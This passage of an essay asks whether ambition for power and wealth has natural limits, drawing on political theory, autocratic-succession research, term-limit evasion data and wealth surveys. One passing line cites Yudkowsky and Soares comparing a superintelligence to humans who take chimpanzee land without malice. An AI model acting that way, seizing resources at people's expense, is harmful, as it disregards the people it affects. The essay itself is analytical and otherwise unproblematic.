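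The scarcity of rank undermines the esteem argument. People admired George Washington for going home partly because victorious generals so seldom did, and the more common the custom became, the less admiration each would earn. A ruler who steps down to become the most admired person in the country is also still competing, in a contest that Russell thinks has no end. He tells of a Renaissance prince whose only regret on his deathbed was that he had once had the Pope and the Emperor together at the top of his tower and had missed the chance to become famous for ever by throwing them both off.

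Some people want power but don't care about esteem. Russell's purest example is Baron Holstein, who directed German foreign policy from 1890 to 1906. He lived in a slum, refused invitations to court, and avoided meeting the Emperor. He had collected secrets that he could use to blackmail the Chancellor, but he used them only to get the policies he preferred. Public applause would not have given him a reason to resign.

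Shame supports part of the argument. Where every president leaves on time, leaving brings no special glory, but refusing to leave is a disgrace, and any number of presidents can avoid disgrace. So a country's first president might leave for glory, and the tenth to avoid shame. The third or fourth could be the hardest to persuade, because leaving is no longer novel but is not yet an established custom.

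### One endless desire among many

Most people have many wants, only some of which can be fully satisfied. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a single insatiable want makes the whole mixture insatiable, because once the others are met, any remaining resources go toward it.

The logic is sound, but it doesn't tell us what such a person would risk. Suppose that a secure life is worth 1 to an agent, that each unit of resources beyond it adds one millionth, and that losing everything is worth 0. With x extra units, the agent's utility is

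u = 1 + x/1,000,000.

This has no ceiling, so the agent is insatiable and will always accept a free unit. Now suppose it has a secure life and nothing more, and can try to seize X units at a 10% risk of losing everything, including the secure life. It should try only if

0.9 × (1 + X/1,000,000) > 1,

which means that X must be more than about 111,000. For a prize of 100,000 units, the attempt is worth 0.99 and the agent stays at home. For 200,000 it is worth 1.08 and the agent goes ahead.

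| Risk of losing everything | Smallest prize worth trying for |
|---|---|
| none | any gain at all |
| 1% | about 10,100 units |
| 10% | about 111,000 units |
| 50% | 1,000,000 units |
| 90% | 9,000,000 units |

So the argument from one endless desire holds for gains that require no sacrifice, and for risky gains only when the prize is large enough. Yudkowsky and Soares's own examples of human insatiability involve gains that require little sacrifice. They expect that most people would take vastly more wealth if they saw an easy opportunity, and they hope that people would go on improving the world for as long as it looked easy and fun. They compare a superintelligence to humans who destroy chimpanzee habitat without malice, because humans can take the chimpanzees' land without giving up their own. Seizing a country is usually much riskier for a person, since the other people in it can fight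 back.

The prize needed to tempt someone depends on how strong their endless desire is. If each unit added only a billionth to the value of what they already had, they would need a prize of about 111 million units to accept a 10% risk of losing everything. Someone who refused every dangerous chance of power for forty years might have been content, or might never have been offered enough.

As an agent becomes more successful, it will accept the same risk for a smaller proportional gain. An agent that already has R extra units needs a prize of more than (1,000,000 + R)/9 to accept a 10% risk of losing everything. With a million extra units, it needs another 222,000, an increase of 22%. With 99 million, it needs an increase of only about 11%. Above 125,000, it will accept every chance to double its extra units at this risk, and will keep accepting until a gamble fails. After seven such gambles,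 it is more likely than not to have lost everything. Its desires have not changed, though an observer would say that its ambition had grown with success. It takes these gambles because the secure life has become a smaller part of what it stands to gain or lose. On the same odds, Pyrrhus would have had about a one in three chance of losing everything during his four campaigns, before he could rest and drink.

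All of this depends on the endless desire being able to add utility without limit. Suppose that extra resources could never add more than 0.1 to the agent's utility, however many it had. It would still accept free resources, but at a 10% risk of losing everything, even an unlimited prize would be worth at most 0.9 × 1.1 = 0.99. That is less than the 1 it started with, so it would always refuse. Russell may be right that nothing short of omnipotence could fully satisfy the love of power, but most people who felt it might still never risk a safe and comfortable life for a throne.

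## The view that circumstances, not appetites, decide who leaves office

Some writers think that rulers may differ in how much power they want, but that what they can safely do depends on rivals, laws, allies and fear. Similarly, Plato's rich man slept soundly in the city but would have been terrified in the wilderness, though he wanted the same things in both places. On this view, if we know only that one ruler left office and another stayed, we can infer little about what either wanted.

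### Power stops where it meets power

In book XI of *The Spirit of the Laws* (1748), the French judge and philosopher Montesquieu says that anyone who holds power tends to abuse it and "to carry his authority as far as it will go". He thinks even virtue needs limits, so a country can't rely on its rulers' good character and has to arrange its government so that one power checks another.

Montesquieu explains the difference between mild and harsh governments in the same way. In most European kingdoms of his day, the king made the laws and carried them out but left his subjects to judge cases, and government was moderate. In Turkey the sultan did all three, and his subjects suffered terribly. Montesquieu took his picture of Turkey from travellers' books, and it isn't reliable. But he doesn't claim that sultans were greedier than kings, and his explanation doesn't require it. He adds that European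 princes who wanted absolute power always began by collecting the great offices of state for themselves, which suggests that they also saw divided power as the obstacle.

Forty years later James Madison, in *The Federalist 51* (1788), turned this idea into a design for the American government. He wanted each branch to have the legal means to resist the others, and its members to have personal reasons for using them. "Ambition must be made to counteract ambition," he wrote. A senator who cares only about being important will still resist a president who tries to govern without the Senate, because the senator's importance depends on the Senate's. Rival interests can make up for what Madison called "the defect of better motives". He also wanted the members of each branch to have little say over the appointment and pay of the others, since a senator who depends on the president for his office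 and salary has much less reason to resist him.

If Madison's design works, a president who obeys the law may be just as ambitious as a ruler in a neighbouring country who discards the constitution. Hamilton hoped the love of fame would make presidents govern well, but Madison's argument doesn't require presidents to have any particular motive.

### Why a tyrant can't simply retire

Checks explain why a ruler doesn't take more, but not why a dictator who has already escaped them doesn't go home and enjoy the money. In Xenophon's *Hiero*, a Greek dialogue from the fourth century BC, Hiero, the tyrant of Syracuse, complains to the poet Simonides that people honour him only out of fear and that he lives like a man under sentence of death. Simonides asks why he doesn't give up his power, and why no tyrant ever has. Hiero says he can't, because no tyrant could repay everyone he had robbed, serve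 all the prison terms he had imposed, or give up a life for each person he had killed.

The conversation is an early statement of the exit dilemma. A ruler who wants to leave has to hand power to somebody, and this can go wrong before or after the handover. Xenophon invented the conversation, so it isn't evidence of what the real Hiero felt.

The political scientists Kokkonen and Sundell (2014) argue in *Delivering Stability* that a ruler keeps generals, ministers and nobles loyal by sharing income with them. Most of them prefer a steady income to a dangerous attempt on the throne, so they stay loyal while they expect the payments to continue. But if nobody knows who will succeed the ruler, they can't count on being paid after the ruler dies, and they begin to prepare for a fight. Each contender expects the winner to get rid of the losers, so even a contented noble has a reason to try for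 the throne. Because the others may rally to whoever moves first, the fight can begin while the old ruler is still alive.

Naming an heir ends the uncertainty over succession but creates a rival. The heir will take over when the ruler dies, and until then can gather followers who want to do well in the next reign. The political scientist John Herz called this the crown-prince problem. The economist Gordon Tullock argued that the safest heir is an eldest son, because he is young enough to wait.

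To see why, suppose that the ruler has w years to live and the heir has L. An heir who waits will rule for L − w years. An heir who strikes now has a chance p of ruling for all L years, and dies if the coup fails. Striking is better if

pL > L − w.

If the ruler has 15 years left, a son with 50 years ahead of him should try to seize power only if his chance of success is above 70%. A brother with 20 years ahead of him should try if his chance is above 25%. Both value a year of power equally, so the brother is more dangerous only because he is older.

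Kokkonen and Sundell tested Tullock's idea on 961 monarchs who ruled 42 European states between 1000 and 1800. Some of these states let the nobles elect a king, some passed the crown to the king's brothers, and others gave it to the eldest son. Fewer monarchs were deposed where the eldest son inherited. But kingdoms that were already stable may have found it easier to settle on one heir, so the rule may explain only part of the difference. Another of their studies, which Opalo describes in *Leadership Succession and the Risk of Civil War in Autocratic Europe*, partly addresses this problem by looking at monarchs who died naturally, since politics doesn't decide when that happens. Across 28 states and 800 years, these deaths made civil war substantially more likely, and inheritance by the eldest son reduced the danger. Princes probably didn't want power any less in the countries that had this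 rule.

Although an heir can threaten a ruler, Konrad and Mui (2017) use a mathematical model in *The Prince—or Better No Prince?* to show that a named heir can also protect the ruler against other challengers. But that protection ends when the ruler retires.

A ruler who steps down depends on his successor's promise of immunity. The successor may make it sincerely, but then takes control of the police and the courts, and nobody can force them to keep their word. Albertus and Menaldo (2014) point out that new leaders can promise not to harm the old elite if it leaves, then punish its members afterwards. The political scientist Alexandre Debs (2010) describes the same problem with the fallen dictator's promises. He can't credibly promise never to use violence again, so the more capable of violence he is, the more reason his successor has to kill him.

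In *The Killing Game*, Egorov and Sonin argue that a ruler who executes a predecessor gains a reputation for it, and is then more likely to be killed by the next ruler. Sparing the old ruler leaves a dangerous enemy alive, but it improves the new ruler's own chances of surviving after losing power. This matters only to a ruler who expects to lose power some day.

Many retiring autocrats prefer to keep some influence to protect themselves, so a nominal exit needn't come from a love of power. But keeping influence can backfire. Karibayeva (2025), in *Ungrateful Successors*, collected 1,272 successions in authoritarian countries between 1946 and 2025, and argues that successors are more likely to turn on a predecessor who stays active in politics. They tend to do so when their own legitimacy is in trouble and the predecessor's rival authority has become a threat.

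### What the ruler's choice reveals

An invented case shows how much these dangers matter. A ruler values another spell in office at 10 and a quiet private life at 6. Staying brings a 20% risk of violent removal, which would cost the ruler the office and a further loss of 50. Leaving brings a 30% risk of a ruinous prosecution, which would cost the ruler the quiet life and also a loss of 50. On average,

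staying is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 50 = −2,

leaving is worth 0.7 × 6 − 0.3 × 50 = −10.8.

Both options are bad, but leaving is much worse, so the ruler stays. If a believable guarantee cuts the risk of prosecution to 2%, leaving is worth 0.98 × 6 − 0.02 × 50 = 4.88, and the ruler leaves. The ruler would leave at any risk below about 14%.

| Value of office | Risk if the ruler stays | Risk if the ruler leaves | Staying is worth | Leaving is worth | Choice |
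|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20% | 30% | −2 | −10.8 | stays |
| 10 | 20% | 2% | −2 | 4.88 | leaves |
| 0 | 20% | 30% | −10 | −10.8 | stays |
| 18 | 20% | 2% | 4.4 | 4.88 | leaves |
| 10 | 2% | 2% | 8.8 | 4.88 | stays |

The ruler in the third row gets no pleasure from office but refuses to leave, so a refusal to leave does not prove that ambition grows with success. The ruler in the fourth row retires despite valuing office three times as much as private life. Retirement is therefore not proof of contentment, which weakens the case that ambition has natural limits.

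Appetite does decide the outcome in the last row, where staying and leaving are both fairly safe and the ruler stays because office is more enjoyable. If private life were worth 12, the same ruler would leave. So a ruler's choice is good evidence of what the ruler wants only when both options are reasonably safe. The last row also shows that a guarantee alone may not get a ruler to leave. The guarantee worked in the second row because staying was dangerous, and rivals of the kind Madison wanted are one source of that danger.

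Real rulers do seem to respond to these risks, and to changes in them. Autocrats are much more likely than democratic leaders to end up dead, in prison or in exile, according to Game Theory 101's *Leader Retirement*. Krcmaric (2018), in *Leaders, Exile, and the Dilemmas of International Justice*, compared leaders who had presided over mass atrocities with leaders who hadn't. For a long time both groups went into exile at almost the same rate. Ferdinand Marcos of the Philippines retired to Hawaii, and Idi Amin of Uganda to a villa in Saudi Arabia. Then, in 1998, governments agreed to create the International Criminal Court, and the British police arrested Chile's former dictator Augusto Pinochet. Since that year, leaders responsible for atrocities have been about six times less likely to go into exile. If they avoided exile simply because brutal people love power more, they should have avoided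 it before 1998 too. Other things changed in the 1990s, but most of them would have affected both groups.

Presidents who face a term limit make a similar calculation. Alexander Baturo (2010), in *The Stakes of Losing Office, Term Limits and Democracy*, argues that presidents are more likely to try to overstay where office is lucrative and where they are unlikely to keep their assets and immunity after leaving. Baturo's later book, *Democracy, Dictatorship, and Term Limits*, adds worries about status. These three factors correspond roughly to the value of office, the risk of leaving and the value of private life in the table. But the pull of income from office also depends on a president's appetites, because the same bribes will tempt some presidents more than others.

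The legal scholars Dixon and Landau recommend term limits that make use of ambition. They think a would-be authoritarian is more likely to obey a ban on consecutive terms than a lifetime ban, because a president who still wants the job can leave office hoping to return.

### Rulers who create the danger they fear

One reply to Hiero is that nobody made him rob, imprison and kill people. Many rulers face prosecution because of what they did to get or keep power, so their circumstances are partly the result of their own choices, some of which they made when they could still have left safely. Appetite may therefore help explain why they refuse to leave, though the evidence for it is in what they did years before.

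The economist Kaushik Basu models how this happens in *The morphing of dictators* (2023). In *How Strong Leaders Morph Into Tyrants*, an article in The Wire that makes the same argument, Basu recalls meeting Daniel Ortega in 2013 and wondering how the man who had helped overthrow Nicaragua's dictator had come to resemble him. In the model, a ruler chooses each term how much wrong to do to stay in office, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the chance of another term equals the amount chosen. Wrongdoing causes remorse. It also makes life after office worse by giving people reasons to investigate and punish the ruler, but a short-sighted ruler ignores that effect when choosing.

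Let another term be worth 10 and private life y, which starts at 6, and let the remorse from an amount of wrongdoing e be 12e². The ruler picks the e that maximises

10e + y(1 − e) − 12e²,

which is e = (10 − y)/24. In the first term this is about 0.17. Suppose that each choice of e reduces the value of private life in the next term to 6 − 36e. If the ruler survives into a second term, private life is worth nothing, and the best choice is about 0.42. In the third term private life is worth −9 and the choice is 0.79. By the fourth the ruler does as much wrong as possible. Office has been worth 10 all along, and an observer would see a monster whose hunger for power had grown every few years. Basu shows that, for some values, the ruler would have done better to serve one clean term and go home.

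This account accepts that rulers create the danger but doesn't treat them as insatiable. The ruler in Basu's model wants office only somewhat more than private life and doesn't look ahead, which Basu compares to putting off a trip to the post office day after day. In *Dictators Walking the Mogadishu Line* (2016), Larcom, Sarr and Willems show that even a rational dictator can get trapped this way and regret it, because past wrongdoing leads to more. They also point to dictators whose conduct improved, such as Jerry Rawlings of Ghana.

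Debs argues that a general with a loyal army is in danger after leaving office, even if he has never used it against anyone, because he frightens his successor. According to Chicago Policy Review's *What Makes Military Dictators Transition Out of Dictatorships?*, Debs concluded that this is why some military dictators set up democratic institutions, under which they can expect a better fate than under another dictator.

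Circumstances can also affect whether a ruler commits the crimes in the first place. According to a Foreign Service Journal (2021) review of his book on international justice, Krcmaric found that some leaders avoid starting atrocities to keep the chance of a safe exile, and that leaders in civil wars who have no such chance are more likely to fight to the end. A guarantee of immunity would get the ruler in the table out of office, but it would also give other rulers less reason to avoid such crimes.

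## Do people want less once they have more?

A ruler's choices are hard to interpret because the ruler may need to stay in office to survive. Researchers can avoid this problem by asking people who are in no danger how much they would like, or by giving some of them more and seeing whether they then want less.

### Money

Bain and Bongiorno (2022), in *Evidence from 33 countries challenges the assumption of unlimited wants*, asked 7,860 people on six continents to imagine their "absolutely ideal life" and say how much money they would have in it. Each person chose a prize in an imaginary lottery, as Bain (2022) explains in *How much money do people want to achieve their ideal life?* The prizes rose in tenfold steps from $10,000 to $100 billion, and the largest would have made the winner the richest person in the world. Every prize was equally likely and came from luck, so people had no reason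 to choose a smaller one to avoid long hours, risky investments or crime.

In 86% of the countries, most people chose $10 million or less. In India and Russia, most chose $1 million or less.

This is a strict test of satiability because the larger prizes were free and no riskier. Even a person with diminishing returns or bounded utility would have taken the $100 billion. Someone who stops at $10 million either has a strictly satiable desire for money or thinks a vast fortune would bring trouble, such as kidnappers and begging relatives. Some people may also have chosen a smaller prize to avoid looking greedy, which is easy when the money is hypothetical.

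Fewer than a quarter of people chose the top prize overall, with the share ranging from 8% to 39% by country. They tended to be younger, to live in cities, and to value power, success and independence. Gender, education and social class made little difference. The top prize was more popular in countries where people accept inequality and put the group before the individual. Almost 40% chose it in Indonesia, compared with under 20% in the UK. The University of Exeter's *Who wants to be a billionaire?* mentions China as an exception to this pattern, since few people there chose it. People who chose the top prize were also more likely to say they would spend it on helping others, but they ranked helping others no higher among their values than anyone else did.

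Most of the people who settled for $10 million presumably had far less than that. If their aspirations rise with their wealth, they might no longer think $10 million was enough once they had it.

The economist Richard Easterlin used an American survey, run between 1975 and 1991, that asked people which of ten goods they had and which they wanted. The list included a second car, nice clothes and a vacation home. He concluded that as people's incomes rose, they went on wanting about two more goods than they had. In *Is modern economics built on a lie?*, Bain objects that Easterlin used selected parts of the data, and sometimes used education as a stand-in for income. Bain and Bongiorno (2024), in *Are people's economic wants insatiable?*, analysed the answers of all 11,865 people in the survey. About a third had no unfulfilled wants, and people with higher incomes had fewer unfulfilled wants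 on average.

A list of ten goods can't show whether people stop wanting more, because someone who owns all ten may want something that isn't on the list, such as a yacht. Bain and Bongiorno therefore looked at broader questions in the same survey. Only about half of the people wanted a lot of money, or a job that paid much more than average. The share who wanted wealth rose between the 1970s and the 1990s, so people's idea of enough seems to depend partly on their society.

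The best evidence for adaptation comes from people who are already rich. In *The Amount and Source of Millionaires' Wealth (Moderately) Predict Their Happiness*, Donnelly, Zheng and colleagues (2018) analysed a survey of 2,026 people in 17 countries who were each worth at least $1 million. Respondents rated their happiness from 1 to 10, and those below 10 said how much more wealth would raise their rating by one point. The most common answer, given by 37%, was that no increase would. Another 22% said they would need to double their wealth, and 18% said they would need 50% more. These proportions were about the same at every level of wealth, so people with $10 million were about as likely as people with $1 million to say they needed twice what they had.

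This pattern could mean that aspirations rise with wealth, but it could also appear if they don't. If happiness rises with the logarithm of wealth, every doubling adds the same amount, so people at every level would ask for the same proportional increase even if their aspirations hadn't changed. In that case, the richest should be much happier than the rest. People worth over $10 million have at least five times as much as people worth under $2 million, which is more than two doublings. If each doubling added a point, they would be over two points happier, but average happiness ranged only from 7.72 to 8.03 across the wealth groups.

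Aspiration adaptation explains this better. The richest have already had the increases that the others are asking for, and they still ask for more. But Donnelly and colleagues compared different millionaires rather than following the same ones as they grew richer, so perhaps the people who got to $10 million had always wanted more. The 37% are also hard to interpret, because people may say that no increase would help if they are content or if they think money can't fix what is wrong.

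### Being happier and wanting more

Arguments about whether money satiates often cite surveys of happiness. In 2010 the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and the economist Angus Deaton reported that happiness rises with income up to about $60,000 to $90,000 a year and then levels off. Matthew Killingsworth, a researcher at the Wharton School, challenged this finding in *Experienced well-being rises with income* (2021). He collected about 1.7 million reports from 33,391 employed American adults on how they felt at that moment or how satisfied they were with their lives. Both measures rose linearly with the logarithm of income, as steeply above $75,000 as below it.

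Kahneman and Killingsworth then reanalysed the data together and found that happiness kept rising up to at least $500,000 a year. They concluded that the 2010 plateau came partly from the survey questions, which could distinguish degrees of unhappiness but not degrees of happiness because so many people gave answers at the top of the scale.

Killingsworth later extended the comparison to the very rich. According to Bloomberg's *You can never have too much money, happiness researcher finds* (2024), people worth millions or billions rated their life satisfaction between 5.5 and 6 out of 7. People earning around $100,000 a year averaged about 4.6, and those earning $15,000 to $30,000 averaged just above 4.

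These figures come from separate surveys. The billionaires were only 49 people on the *Forbes* list of the wealthiest Americans who answered a survey published in 1985. The millionaires were the ones Donnelly and colleagues studied. In one of their two samples, average satisfaction was 5.79 in the least satisfied wealth group and 5.97 in the most satisfied, although the richest people had at least five times as much as the poorest. So the large gap is between ordinary earners and millionaires, and among millionaires satisfaction varies little with wealth. Knowledge at Wharton, the school's magazine, adds that Killingsworth's study doesn't prove that money causes happiness. Cheerful people may also earn more.

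Even if more money makes people happier at every level of income, they may not want it without limit. Happiness surveys measure how people feel with what they have, whereas Bain and Bongiorno asked how much people would choose. A doctor who would be slightly happier with twice her income may still turn down the extra work because she would rather see her children, or may never think about it. Pyrrhus, by contrast, kept wanting conquests that wouldn't make him happier. Killingsworth's results count against Epicurus's view that wealth beyond a modest amount adds no pleasure, but they don't show how many people pursue wealth endlessly.

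### Status

The psychologists Zhechen Wang, Jolanda Jetten and Niklas Steffens (2020) tested whether having more makes people want more. They asked over 1,000 Americans how far they agreed with statements such as "I want to have lots of money." People with higher incomes, and people who placed themselves in a higher social class, agreed more strongly. The same pattern appeared in survey data from over 150,000 people in 78 countries and regions. Wang describes the work in an article for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology.

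These surveys can't show whether wealth increases the desire for wealth or the desire leads people to become wealthy. So the researchers ran two experiments in which people imagined starting a new life in an invented society called Bimboola. The researchers randomly assigned them to be wealthy or less wealthy. The wealthy group chose among mansions, sports cars and luxury holidays, and the others among shabby houses, old cars and cheap outings. Afterwards the wealthy group reported a stronger desire for wealth. They also agreed more with statements such as "My wealth defines who I am", and Wang and colleagues think this is why they wanted more.

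Random assignment solves the problem that Russell's rich ladies left open, because the two groups were alike before the experiment. But pretending to be rich for a few minutes is very different from being rich for twenty years, and looking at pictures of mansions may stir up desire as an advertisement does.

Wang and colleagues asked about something different from Bain and Bongiorno, which may explain why their results seem to conflict. Wang and colleagues measured how strongly people care about wealth, while Bain and Bongiorno measured how much would be enough for people and how far they fell short of it. A landowner may think of herself as a rich person, hate the thought of losing her estate, and still not want a second one. She would be hard to force out but would not threaten her neighbours.

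In *Restless in an Unequal World* (2022), Wang, Jetten and Steffens found that inequality increases the desire for wealth and status. They ran two experiments, with 321 and 596 people, and analysed answers from 141,477 people in 73 countries and regions. The effect didn't depend on how rich the society was. Inequality made poorer people want to improve their lives, while richer people were more concerned with how they compared with others.

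In *Striving for superiority*, Anderson and Hildreth (2016) tested whether people want respect or want more respect than others get. They brought 226 students into a laboratory in groups of five, had them rate one another, and then gave them invented results. They told some students that the group had rated them 6 out of 7, and others 4. They also told each student that the other members had received an average of either 6 or 4.

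| Own rating | Others' rating | What the students reported |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4 | felt best |
| 6 | 6 | felt less good than when the others had 4 |
| 4 | 4 | felt about the same as when everyone had 6 |
| 4 | 6 | felt worst |

Students with a 6 felt better when the others had a 4, though this difference was only just statistically significant. When everyone had the same rating, it made no difference to how they felt whether it was high or low. The pattern was similar for men and women, and for more and less narcissistic people.

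Anderson and Hildreth then asked 715 people online to choose between two imaginary groups. In one version, they could have a status of 5 where others averaged 6, or a status of 4.5 where others averaged 4. People generally preferred to outrank the others, even when this gave everyone less status. So respect looks like a positional good. The experiments don't show whether a person at the top of one group would be content or would look for a larger one.

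### Power

People who want power might be after influence, which is control over what happens to other people, or autonomy, which is freedom from other people's control. Joris Lammers and colleagues (2016) ran nine studies in Europe, the United States and India to find out which they wanted. People who saw a powerful position as a source of autonomy wanted it more, but seeing it as a source of influence made no such difference. Gaining autonomy, but not influence, reduced the desire for power.

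In one of these experiments, people imagined that their employer had offered them a promotion with more prestige and power but no more money. Most wouldn't take it, according to a New York Magazine article quoted on *Pressemitteilungen & Medienberichterstattung*, the press page of C-SEB, a research centre in Cologne.

Inesi, Botti and colleagues (2011), in *Power and Choice*, had already proposed that people want both power and choice because each gives them a sense of control over their lives. They predicted that someone who lacks one will want the other more, and that getting the other will satisfy the need for control. On this theory, a clerk who can't choose his own hours might want to become the manager, and lose interest if he could choose them.

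These findings are the best support so far for the view that ambition has natural limits, because they concern power itself, and Aristotle and Epicurus offered little support for the idea that the desire for power is limited. A person can have enough freedom from other people's control. The findings also fit the preference Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn described for guaranteed control of one's own life over a gamble on controlling ten lives. But the desire to be free from others' control can also keep a ruler in office if leaving would mean prison.

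If people seek power in order to be free, it matters whether power makes them free. *Does Influence Beget Autonomy?* (Leach, Weick and Lammers, 2017) combined a new experiment on 298 students with data on 498 people from earlier studies. Participants wrote about a time when they had, for example, controlled others, been controlled or been free of control. They then rated how much influence and autonomy they had felt.

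People who lacked autonomy also felt they had little influence. But those who described controlling others felt no more autonomous than those who described having no control over others, and less autonomous than those who described being free. The researchers had expected influence to bring autonomy. They then surveyed 266 more students and found that influence and autonomy were linked among people with little power, but the link weakened as power grew. They suggest that a manager gains responsibilities and scrutiny along with influence.

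So an ambitious person may climb for years looking for freedom that each promotion fails to bring. Leach and colleagues think people may expect too much from power, perhaps because tyrants and rich bankers come to mind more easily than overworked managers. Some people would learn from the disappointment and stop, but others might conclude that they hadn't climbed high enough, and they could be right. Leach and colleagues mention a hint in the last of Lammers's nine studies that people at the very top of an organisation do gain autonomy, since nobody above them can judge them. If that holds for countries, a president who wants only to be left alone may see the courts and the legislature as the last bodies with control over him, and could want to get rid of them even though a quiet private life would satisfy him.

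### From students to rulers

Of the 298 students in Leach and colleagues' experiment, 243 were women, and the average age was 19. Many people in the other studies were paid online participants. The experiments lasted minutes or hours, and none gave anyone real power over other people's lives. Leach and colleagues say that research rarely captures what happens among the most powerful people.

Such samples are still useful for testing claims about people in general. The lottery prizes chosen by 7,860 people are enough to cast doubt on the claim in economics textbooks that everybody's wants are unlimited. Experiments can also show that a mechanism exists, such as people tying their idea of themselves to their wealth. It is much harder to estimate from these samples how many rulers have limited ambitions, because people don't become rulers at random.

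As in the example of the sociopaths, a small group that is much keener on high office can make up a large share of the people who seek it. If 10% of people have open-ended ambition and are 20 times as likely as others to seek the top, they count as 200 against the others' 90, and so make up 200/290 of the seekers, or about 69%. In general, if p is the share of people with open-ended ambition and r is how many times as likely they are to seek the top, their share of the seekers is

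pr / (pr + 1 − p).

The table gives this share for several values, using the lowest and highest shares of people who chose the top prize in the countries Bain and Bongiorno studied. Those people wanted unlimited money, but not necessarily unlimited power.

| Share of the population | Twice as likely to seek the top | 5 times as likely | 20 times as likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | 15% | 30% | 63% |
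| 10% | 18% | 36% | 69% |
| 39% | 56% | 76% | 93% |

Nobody has measured r, but a value as high as 20 could build up from smaller differences. Suppose that reaching the top takes five steps, perhaps from party member to local councillor and eventually leader, and that at each step people with open-ended ambition are 1.82 times as likely as the others to go on. They are then 1.82⁵, or about 20, times as likely to reach the top. The people in Bain and Bongiorno's survey who wanted unlimited money also placed more value on power, so it is reasonable to think r is above 1.

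The calculation covers only those who seek office. Voters or party officials might prefer modest candidates, which would lower the share among those who win office. Choosing leaders by lot from the whole population would bring the share back to 10%.

Most people could therefore have satiable ambitions while most rulers do not, even if power changes nobody. If power also increases ambition, as Wang and colleagues' experiments suggest wealth does, rulers would be even harder to satisfy.

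### Giving away wealth and keeping control

Some very rich people give away most of their money but keep control of the company that made it. In 2015 Mark Zuckerberg and Priscilla Chan promised to give away 99% of their Facebook shares during their lives, and Facebook said Zuckerberg would keep a majority of the votes for the foreseeable future.

A more recent case is Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude and filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026. Its seven co-founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their equity (Lichtenberg 2026, *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). They can do so without losing their votes, because they belong to a company that owns a single special share carrying 50.1% of the vote (Wise 2026, *Anthropic IPO Live*).

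The founders don't control everything. A separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, elects a majority of the board, and its trustees may not directly hold Anthropic stock. The special share decides almost everything else that comes to a shareholder vote. The founders' control would end if fewer than three of them remained in the holding company for 90 days. The trust's power has no end date, though it can be amended.

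People may part with money more easily than control because money has steeply diminishing returns. Suppose a founder has $10 billion and values wealth w at w/(w + k), which stays below 1. Set k at $10 million, the amount that most people in most of Bain and Bongiorno's countries thought would be enough or more than enough. Giving away 80% of the fortune would lower its value to the founder from 0.999 to 0.995, so even someone who cared nothing for the recipients would hardly notice the loss. But giving away even a few votes can end a majority holder's control, because a block of 50.1% can win any ordinary vote by itself, while a block of 49.9% can lose one.

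Founders may also want control for its own sake or as a means to something else, such as stopping new shareholders from changing the company's purpose. Neither the pledge nor the special share shows which reason applies at Anthropic. With one vote per share, founders who gave away 80% of their shares would also give away 80% of their votes, and doing so would be some evidence that they cared more about giving than about control. The special share lets them make the gift without having to choose between the two.

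## How often rulers give up power

Political scientists have counted how thousands of rulers left office, which gives evidence about real power that experiments on students can't. Their results differ because they studied different groups of rulers. Most presidents who reach the end of their last legal term leave office. Among dictators, fewer than half of handovers happen by agreement, and nobody seems to have counted how many of those agreed handovers involved a ruler who could have stayed.

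### Presidents at the end of their terms

Versteeg and colleagues (2020), in *The Law and Politics of Presidential Term Limit Evasion*, studied countries that had presidential term limits at any time after 2000. They identified 234 cases in 106 countries in which a president's last permitted term was due to end, and used news reports and earlier research to find out how each president responded.

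About a third of the presidents who reached the end of their last term tried to stay, and roughly one in three of those attempts failed. Outside the strongest democracies, about half tried to stay. The first two rows of the table show these fractions as numbers per 100 presidents. The second row is based on the assumption that attempts succeed as often outside the strongest democracies as overall, which should be nearly right because the vast majority of attempts happened outside them.

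| Out of every 100 | Try to stay | Stay | Try and fail | Never try | Leave |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Presidents who reached their limit | 33 | 22 | 11 | 67 | 78 |
| The same, outside the strongest democracies | 50 | 33 | 17 | 50 | 67 |
| All 234 dates on the list | 26 | 17 | 9 | 74 | 83 |

The third row uses a different denominator. Versteeg and colleagues found 60 attempts, 40 of them successful, and 60 is only about a quarter of 234. Their figure of a third presumably leaves out presidents who died, resigned or lost an election before they reached the limit.

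Whichever row we use, most presidents with a term limit leave office when they reach it, so the claim that rulers hardly ever give up power is false for them.

The table is much weaker evidence of what these presidents wanted. Of the 78 who left, 11 had just tried to stay, and some of the 67 who never tried also wanted to. Jerry Rawlings of Ghana admitted that he had wanted to stay on but didn't try because he knew it would never work, so Versteeg and colleagues didn't count him as an attempt. Nor did they count Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva of Brazil, who turned down his supporters' proposal for an amendment to give him a third term. That looks more like giving up power voluntarily, although Brazilian law let him run again after a gap, and he won the presidency back in 2022.

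Versteeg and colleagues also say that nobody has measured how much term limits themselves cause presidents to leave. Countries where presidents obey the limit may have strong opposition parties, or a custom of rotating power, that would lead presidents to leave even without a limit.

Counting by dates also makes departures look more common than counting by years does. Suppose that over 24 years, every president in one country leaves at the eight-year limit, while a president in a neighbouring country abolishes the same limit on reaching it and stays for the whole period. The first country adds three departures to the count. The second adds only one evasion, because it no longer has a limit for anyone to reach. Three of the four presidents left on time, but for the last 16 years one of the two countries had a president who had stayed past the limit. The count by dates therefore measures how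 presidents behave when they reach a limit, but not how many people live under one who stayed longer.

### How presidents stay

All the presidents in the survey found some legal way round the constitution rather than simply ignoring it. Versteeg and colleagues sort the methods into five groups.

| Main method | Attempts | Successes |
|---|---|---|
| Amending the constitution | 40 | 25 |
| Writing a new constitution and counting terms from zero | 5 | 5 |
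| Asking judges to reinterpret the limit | 6 | 5 |
| Installing a successor whom the old president hopes to control | 6 | 2 |
| Delaying the election | 3 | 3 |

All sixteen presidents who proposed amendments to abolish term limits succeeded, while eleven of the fifteen who asked for only one more term failed. Versteeg and colleagues think this is because presidents choose their proposals according to their strength. A president who controls parliament and the courts can ask for unlimited terms, while one who doesn't asks for less and may not get it. So the size of the request reflects a president's power, and a president who asks for only one more term may still want to stay longer.

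Some presidents seek to loosen their term limits more than once. The peace agreement that ended Tajikistan's civil war in 1997 limited the president to a single seven-year term. In 2003 Emomali Rahmon held a referendum that allowed him two more terms, and in 2016 he held another that removed the limit. His ambition may have grown with success, or he may have wanted to rule for life from the start and waited until he was strong enough to say so.

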